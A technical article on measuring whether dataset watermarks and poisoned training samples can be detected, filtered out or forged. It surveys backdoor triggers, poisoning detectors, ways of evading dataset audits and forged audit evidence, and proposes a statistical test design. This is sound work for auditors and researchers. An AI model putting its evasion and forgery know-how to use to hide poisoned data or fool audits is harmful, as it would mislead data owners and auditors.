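According to Chakraborty and colleagues, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, which is 100 for a TV of 10%. That many are enough in general, but some modifications can be detected with fewer. For example, if 10% of modified samples contained something that never occurs in clean ones, 29 samples would reveal the modification 95% of the time.

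*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the result assumes independent samples and two known distributions. A developer can rarely assume either. For example, a contributor's photographs may all come from the same unusual camera.

Averaging works poorly when only a few samples are modified. In the collection of 2,000 clips with 20 noisy ones, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation per noisy clip would raise the overall average by only 0.11 standard errors. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the increase about 6% of the time.

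*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a test for whether a small fraction of a collection's samples are modified. It compares the number of samples with very low p-values to the number expected by chance, and it doesn't require knowing how many samples are modified or how strongly. For example, if 1,280 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images are modified and score two standard deviations higher on average, the average score of the collection rises by only 2.3 standard errors. But about 1,455 images would score above the level that 0.1% of clean images exceed, compared with 1,280 in an unmodified collection, a difference of 4.9 standard errors.

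The developer would then have good evidence that someone had modified the collection, but would still not know which images to remove, since only 12% of those 1,455 are modified. The evidence also depends on knowing very precisely how clean images score. If 0.114% of clean images exceeded the threshold instead of 0.1%, an unmodified collection would produce the same count.

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, have studied this problem for decades. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes "pooled steganalysis", which combines evidence from many files when only some may contain hidden data. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains the *square root law*, which says that four times as much material can hide only twice as much information at the same risk of detection.

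The example with averages follows the same law. If 1% of the samples are modified, the shift grows from 0.11 standard errors in a collection of 2,000 to 2.5 in a collection of a million. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cites models of steganography in which the law doesn't hold and the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the material.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the search for hidden messages as a statistical test between innocent and modified files. He measures security by the relative entropy D between the two distributions, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that KL matching also uses. For independent samples, D simply adds up, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects it to TV:

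TV for n samples ≤ √(nD/2)

In the example with normal distributions, D is 0.031 per sample, so TV is at most 12.5% for one sample and 25% for four. From 64 samples on, the formula no longer rules out perfect detection. If D is 0, no number of samples helps. Cachin proves that schemes with D = 0, called perfectly secure, exist if the innocent files meet certain conditions.

A data watermark could be perfectly secure in this sense too. An owner could film every scene twice, publish one of the two clips at random and keep the other private. The published clips would be ordinary, so a detector would have nothing to find. A model trained on them might still be more confident about the published clips than about the private ones, and an audit could test for this. The difference might be too small to measure, which is a reason for owners to add noise despite the risk of detection.

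### Planted features and natural ones

For photographs, it isn't clear what a detector should count as a modification. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they contained a hat. The hat works as a backdoor trigger, but a picture of a cat with a hat is also plausible and correctly labeled.

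Some triggers work without any modified training data. ImageNet models tend to label a picture "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, because of what the ordinary training images look like. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, including in a language model.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the modification. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned samples are separate from clean ones in a network's features. Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the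 model's output the most.

To estimate this strength, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10. They then removed the most suspicious images and trained a new model. The table shows its accuracy on test images with the trigger, for three of their eight set-ups. A low figure means the attack still works:

| Detector | Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned (first set-up) | Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned (second set-up) | Correct labels, 5% poisoned |
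|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| SPECTRE | 20.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 78.2% | 85.6% |
| Inverse Self-Paced Learning | 86.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 85.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

In the first set-up, all three detectors that look for separate groups of features failed, while both of the others restored nearly normal accuracy. Someone who had tested only those three could truthfully have reported that the attack survived three well-known detectors. In the other two set-ups, spectral signatures did much better than activation clustering and SPECTRE, so detectors with similar assumptions don't always fail together.

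The strongest-feature assumption suits successful backdoors, which have to change the model's answers. It suits faint watermarks much less well, because noise that only makes a model slightly more confident about a few clips is unlikely to be the strongest feature in a collection.

### Detectors built for one modification

Claims about detection have often failed once someone who knew the method tested them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and all ten failed against examples designed to evade them. The detectors' designers had been too optimistic. A data owner who uses watermarks risks the same mistake with a developer who knows how the watermark works.

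The builder of an *informed detector* knows the modification method but not its secret key. NightShade and Glaze, for example, are public tools that slightly alter pictures to make it harder for image generators to learn from them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such tools to produce examples for an informed detector, which then recognised 99.98% of NightShade images without flagging any clean ones.

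If these rates hold generally, the TV between NightShade images and clean ones is at least 99.98%, even though the changes are hard to notice. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the tools producing regular patterns from a fairly narrow range of possible changes. A secret key doesn't help much if every key produces the same recognisable kind of pattern.

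Yuan and colleagues did not include an informed detector in their filtering test. They have published code for adding their noise, so a developer could create training examples for such a detector without knowing which clips the owner modified. It is unclear whether the detector would work, because natural video also contains irregular textures.

### Altering the data instead of filtering it

A developer who changes every sample can weaken a watermark without detecting it. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, for instance, paraphrasing weakened poison that the filters had hardly detected. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can defeat image protections without special training.

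In *DATABench*, Shao and colleagues tested nine dataset audits against 17 ways of hiding that a model was trained on a dataset. Six of these alter the data before training, four change the training itself and seven act on the finished model. None of the audits was robust against all 17. Most of the tests used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10, which should favour the audits because they tend to work best on simple datasets.

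One kind of automatic denoising made five of the nine audits fail and lowered the models' accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. With the trigger-based watermark of Li, Zhu and colleagues, the share of the owner's test images that got the expected answer fell from 100% to 16%. Shao and colleagues report that another kind of denoising defeated seven audits but lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points. They count an attempt as failed if it loses more than 10% of accuracy, so this result is less convincing.

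Two watermarks that give some images wrong labels survived all the changes to training, while two clean-label watermarks failed in nearly every case. This is a problem for owners, because wrong labels are also among the easiest modifications to find. In a test with a different type of network and 100 ImageNet classes, audits using the two clean-label watermarks failed even when no one tried to evade them.

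### Screening the owner's queries

Three of the 17 methods leave the model alone and try to recognise the owner's queries during the audit. Two of them are standard outlier detectors, k-NN and a support vector machine (SVM), which flags inputs outside a learned boundary. These are the two detectors that gave such different results for the trigger-based watermark, and the Domain Watermark reverses their order:

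| Watermark | Success rate without screening | With k-NN | With SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based (Li, Zhu and colleagues) | 100% | 99.6% | 1.8% |
| Domain Watermark | 67.2% | 13.6% | 62.4% |

A test with only k-NN would have made the trigger-based watermark look safe and the Domain Watermark look weak, and a test with only the SVM would have led to the opposite conclusion.

These results are also for audit queries, not training samples, and the two differ especially in the Domain Watermark. Its training images look almost exactly like the originals, while its queries are unusual images that only a model trained on the watermarked data should classify correctly. A detector could easily recognise the queries but miss every modified training image.

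### Forged evidence

Someone who wants to accuse an innocent developer can also manipulate an audit. In Shao and colleagues' forgery tests, the accuser altered images until an existing model reacted to them as if it had been trained on them. They tried five methods, both with full access to the model and with access only to its answers. The counts below apply the paper's decision thresholds to its results. Two variants of one watermark, UBW, share a row:

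| Audit | Accused the model without forgery | Forgeries that led to an accusation, full access | Forgeries that led to an accusation, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dataset Inference | yes | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Rapid | no | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Data-use Auditing | no | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Trigger-based watermark | no | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UBW | no | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
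| Domain Watermark | no | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ZeroMark | no | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about forgery, because those audits accused the innocent model anyway. In the other rows, most forgeries succeeded when the accuser had full access. The clear exception was ZeroMark, which looks for traces of the watermark at the boundaries between the model's answers. Shao and colleagues attribute its resistance to its more complicated procedure. Although ZeroMark resisted false accusations, it also failed to recognise guilty models under every change to training that they tried.

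Data-use Auditing is the closest of these to the video audit, since the data owner also publishes one version of each sample and keeps another private. Forgers with full access to the model obtained an accusation after the audit had examined at most 0.24% of the samples. The video audit's false-positive rate of zero doesn't rule out a similar forgery, because Yuan and colleagues measured it with clips that the owner had chosen honestly.

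A forger can keep adjusting the evidence until the audit supports a false accusation. The forgeries in these tests all required access to a finished model. Requiring owners to commit publicly to their evidence before the suspect model exists would make this kind of forgery much harder, but a forger might still prepare evidence with a similar model.

### Why standard detectors are still useful

Standard detectors take little compute. Shao and colleagues found that screening queries with k-NN or an SVM added little to the running time, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models to examine one small dataset. A researcher with a new watermark can usually run several standard detectors on the same features in an afternoon.

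Standard detectors also let researchers compare papers. If two watermarks are tested against the same k-NN detector with the same network, data and threshold, the difference in detection rates probably comes from the watermarks. Results from informed detectors are harder to compare, because a low detection rate may only mean that the researchers put little effort into building the detector.

Many developers would also choose a standard detector. Someone who downloads millions of images doesn't know which published method, if any, a contributor has used. They could run a separate informed detector for each method, but the false positives would soon add up. If twenty detectors each independently flagged a random 1% of clean images, together they would discard about 18% of them. A watermark that survives general-purpose filters may therefore be good enough for an owner whose data is a small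 part of a large web collection, but not for one whose dataset is valuable enough for a developer to study how it was marked.

Standard detectors can show that a watermark is weak, even though passing their tests proves little. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector first against a strong existing attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because a detector that fails this test will also fail harder ones. Likewise, if an ordinary k-NN detector finds most of the modified samples at an acceptable false-positive rate, that is enough to show that the watermark is easy to remove, without building an informed detector.

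## Designing a detectability test

A test that avoids most of these problems takes eight steps:

1. Write down the claim, such as "these filters can't find the watermark" or "the audit still works after filtering". The two claims need different measurements, and it is tempting to switch to whichever one comes out well.
2. Fix what the developer who runs the filter knows and how much data they may discard. Without a limit, a filter can catch every modified sample by discarding everything.
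3. Choose detectors that make different assumptions and use different networks, because detectors with the same network can all fail for the same reason.
4. Add a positive control to show that the detectors work, and run them on the unmodified dataset to see what they flag anyway.
5. Try a range of thresholds, and discard the lowest scores as well as the highest, because modified samples can look unusually normal.
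6. Train an informed detector on samples made with fresh keys, because a developer can study the method but doesn't have the owner's key.
7. Freeze all settings and run each filter once on modified samples that played no part in choosing them, so that luck in the earlier steps can't affect the result.
8. Train models on what the filters leave and audit them, because removal counts don't show whether the trace survives.

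### An example with 50,000 clips

The numbers in this example are invented. An owner has added faint noise to 500 of 50,000 video clips. The developer has 2,000 clean clips, knows the watermarking method but not the key, and will accept losing 5% of the collection, so each filter removes 2,500 clips. The researcher running the test picks five detectors:

- k-NN, with features from a public video network
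- ViM, with features from a second public network of a different design
- spectral signatures, with features from a model trained on the published clips
- a ranking of the clips by their training loss in that model
- an informed detector, trained on other clips with the same kind of noise

A test is also worth repeating with other networks. Yang and colleagues tried SCR with four network designs, and its average detection rate stayed above 98.9% on all three datasets. This is good evidence that their result doesn't depend on one network.

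### Positive controls and unmodified data

If a detector finds nothing, the modification may be well hidden or the detector may not work. To find out which, the researcher makes a copy of the collection in which 500 clips have much stronger noise. A detector that flags 480 of them works, but if it flags only 30, its failure to find the faint noise is little evidence that the noise is well hidden.

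Testing a watermark at several strengths is better than testing it at one, because the results show how close it is to being detectable. For text, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a method that could provide a scale of strengths. A language model writes the test samples at sampling temperatures from 0.8 to 3. The text looks ordinary at low temperatures and approaches random tokens as the temperature rises. A researcher could look for the temperature at which a filter starts to catch the samples.

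A positive control also has to suit the detector. To see how well their audit could work at best, Bouaziz and colleagues trained some models on ImageNet with exact copies of their secret keys added, which are images of random pixels. These copies would be a poor control for a k-NN detector that compares the images with one another. If copies of ten keys make up 0.1% of ImageNet, there are about 128 copies of each, so a copy's nearest neighbours would be identical to it and the detector would rank it among the most normal images. Many different random images would be a better control.

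Running the filters on the unmodified collection shows whether the chosen clips stood out before anyone changed them. In the video watermark they may well have, because the owner picks clips from among those whose predictions the noise changes most. If a filter removes 40 of the 500 modified clips and 38 of the same 500 in their original form, it has probably found unusual clips rather than noise, and the owner should pick different clips instead of making the noise fainter. This may not reduce accuracy much, since Yuan and colleagues found that their audit was only slightly less accurate when they picked clips at random.

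The comparison group allows a similar check without a second dataset. Its clips come from the same candidates but are unmodified, so a filter that responds only to unusual clips should remove about the same share of both groups.

### Choosing settings on separate samples

A test should cover both ends of the ranking because a detector can rate poisoned images as much more normal than clean ones. In Yang and colleagues' BAAT test on CIFAR-10, this happened with PSBD, a detector that measures how predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off. It flagged 26.4% of the clean images but only 0.2% of the poisoned ones. That is one in every 500 poisoned images, whereas flagging the same share of images at random would have caught about 130.

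But trying many settings makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose the researcher tries ten versions of each of the five detectors in both directions, for 100 results. If every version is no better than chance and the results are independent, the best one will still remove about 37 of the 500 modified clips on average, compared with 25 for a single version. In practice the results overlap, so the effect is smaller. A researcher who wants the watermark to look good can also bias the result the other way by reporting the settings that found the fewest clips.

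The solution is to choose the settings on a separate set of modified clips, made with a different key, and use the 500 final clips only once. Thresholds should also be set on separate clean data. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold of their basic word-frequency filter to flag 5% of Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. The filter then flagged 3.6% of their own clean data. When there are too few clean samples to set some aside, a detector can score each one as if it weren't in the reference set, as SCR does.

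Chen and colleagues' filter fits a mixture of normal distributions to its scores. They chose to use three distributions after comparing AUROCs, which a developer couldn't do because it requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. With a single distribution, the AUROC was only between 60% and 80%. Three was consistently the best number in their tests, so it may also work for new attacks, but confirming that would require testing it on them.

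### How many removals count as detection

A filter that removes 5% of the clips at random would remove 25 of the 500 modified ones on average. The standard deviation is

√(2,500 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 4.85

where 0.01 is the share of modified clips and 0.95 is the share of clips that the filter keeps.

For a single detector, 34 or more removals would be significant at the usual 5% level. But if five independent detectors are all useless, the chance that at least one reaches 34 is about 21%. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the researcher can test each detector at 1%. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the detectors' results are correlated. It raises the threshold to 37 removals by the normal approximation, or 38 by the exact calculation. If the researcher had not fixed the direction of each score in advance, there would be ten tests instead of five, and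 the threshold would be 39.

Suppose the best filter removes 40 modified clips. A random filter would remove that many only about once in 400 tries, or once in 80 after the correction for five detectors. If the best filter also removes far fewer of the originals, it has detected the watermark. But it has removed only 8% of the modified clips and left 460 in the training data.

If a filter removes exactly 25 clips, the researcher can conclude only that it probably catches less than about 7% of such clips, not that it is useless.

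### What the audit adds

A filter that removes 450 modified clips changes the conclusion, because only 50 remain. To estimate the effect on the video audit, suppose again that every modified clip left in the training data counts towards an accusation, and every removed one does so half of the time. The audit still uses all 500 clips. The third column shows how far the audit's rank sum is above its average for an innocent model:

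| Modified clips removed | Modified clips left | Rank sum above chance (standard deviations) | Models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 18.4 | practically all |
| 40 | 460 | 17.8 | practically all |
| 375 | 125 | 4.8 | more than 99% |
| 450 | 50 | 1.9 | about a third |

A real audit would probably do worse. A watermark can weaken sharply when less of the data is modified. When Bouaziz and colleagues modified 0.01% of ImageNet instead of 0.1%, the share of keys that models got right fell from 87.5% to 5%, which is no longer statistically significant. The comparison is only rough because their smaller watermark did not come from filtering the larger one.

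A researcher should report the audit's test statistic as well as its verdict. In the row with 375 removals, the rank sum is much closer to chance, but the audit still flags almost every model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured this kind of weakening in an audit of how much a model reveals about its training data. The defence filtered out about 75% of the 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images used in the test, which substantially reduced the leakage that the audit could demonstrate.

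If the audit fails after filtering, the loss of data may have caused the failure, so the researcher also needs models trained after random removal of the same number of clips. Training some models on altered clips is also worthwhile. Yuan and colleagues tried smoothing the clips, blurring them, removing fine detail, and adding similar noise to 10% of them. Their audit was right every time with TimeSformer, a more recent type of video network.

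### When training is costly

Scoring clips is usually much cheaper than training models, so a researcher can afford many more modified samples than models. This table shows how the number of modified samples affects what a test can detect, if each filter removes 5% of the data and there are five detectors:

| Modified samples scored | Expected by chance | Removals needed | Catch rate that the test would detect 80% of the time |
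|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 8 | 20% |
| 500 | 25 | 38 | 8.6% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 287 | 6% |

Modifying 5,000 clips in one collection would raise the modified share to 10%, which could make the modified clips easier or harder to find. It is better to make ten versions of the collection, each with a different set of 500 modified clips, and add up the removals.

The researcher can then train fewer models by auditing only the filter that removed the most modified clips. Splitting a budget of 30 models among five filters gives six per filter, and six correct accusations out of six show only that the true-positive rate is at least 61%. Using all 30 models for one filter raises this lower bound to 90% if every accusation is correct. If two filters removed similar numbers of modified clips, the researcher needs to audit both, because the one that removed fewer might still weaken the audit more.

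The owner may not need innocent models if the published mark is picked at random, because the false-positive rate then has a guaranteed limit, as it does for invisible characters in text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) proves this in general and gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can later check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published number than to other numbers that could have been picked.

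They also explain why testing one innocent model on many other samples is not a substitute. Suppose half of all innocent models have a loss of 0 on a particular sample and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other unseen sample is always 1. An audit that accuses a model if its loss is below 0.5 would wrongly accuse half of the innocent models over this sample, but a test on the other samples would find no false positives.

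Another way to save on training is *one-run auditing*, which adds each of many test samples to a single training set with a probability of 50%. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which samples were in it. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, contrast this with the standard method, which takes far more than 100 training runs. The drawback is that test samples can interfere with each other, especially similar ones. For least-squares regression, Dagréou and colleagues prove that adding sample 1 doesn't affect the loss on sample 2 if

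x₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₂ = 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs and the rows of X are the other training inputs. Clips with similar noise could be a bad case. A model that learns to ignore the noise on the clips it has seen may also ignore it on the others, and the difference the auditor is looking for would shrink. A single run also can't show whether the result holds for other types of network.

Training several models on the same watermarked data provides less evidence than it may seem to. Bouaziz and colleagues trained four models for each experiment and combined their p-values. In one difficult set-up, where the owner and the developer used different types of network, each of the four models got one key out of ten right. A model not trained on the watermarked data has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one right, but combining the four results gave a p-value of 1.6%. This calculation assumes that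 the results are independent, but models trained on the same images may well respond alike to the same keys. Using fresh keys for each model would avoid this problem.

Testing on a smaller dataset also saves compute, but it isn't obvious how many samples to modify. If the full collection has 500 modified clips among 50,000, a pilot with 5,000 clips could keep the same share, with 50 modified clips, or the same number, with 500. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered in their experiments, since 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. They contrast this with earlier work on backdoors, where the number mattered. For a new method, it is safest to run pilots of two sizes before relying on either rule.

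### What to report

A report on the 50,000-clip example might include these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Clips for the filters, models for the audit |
| Counts behind each rate | Removed 40 of 500 modified clips and 2,460 of 49,500 clean ones |
| Share removed | 2,500 of 50,000 clips (5%) |
| Chance rate | 5%, or 25 modified clips; 38 needed for detection with five detectors |
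| Reference data | 2,000 clean clips from the same source; settings chosen on 500 other modified clips |
| Controls | Removed 480 of 500 clips with strong noise and 26 of the 500 unmodified originals |
| Audit before and after filtering | Accused 10 of 10 models before and 30 of 30 after, with the test statistic for each |

What the researcher can conclude depends on the combination of results:

| Result | Justified wording |
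|---|---|
| All filters remove about 25 modified clips and find the positive control | "These filters did no better than chance", but not "the watermark is undetectable" |
| All filters remove about 25 modified clips and miss the positive control | "The filtering test was inconclusive" |
| A filter removes only 2 modified clips | "The detector rates modified clips as unusually normal, so the reversed score needs testing" |
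| A filter removes 40 modified clips and 38 of their originals | "The filter finds these clips unusual even without the noise" |
| A filter removes 40 modified clips and 26 of their originals, and the audit still works | "The filter detects the watermark but doesn't stop the audit" |
| A filter removes 450 modified clips, and the audit still works | "The audit survives the loss of most modified clips" |
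| A filter removes 450 modified clips, and the audit fails, but works after random removal | "The filter defeats the audit" |
| The audit still works, but nobody counted the removed clips | "The audit survived filtering", with no claim about whether the filters found the watermark |
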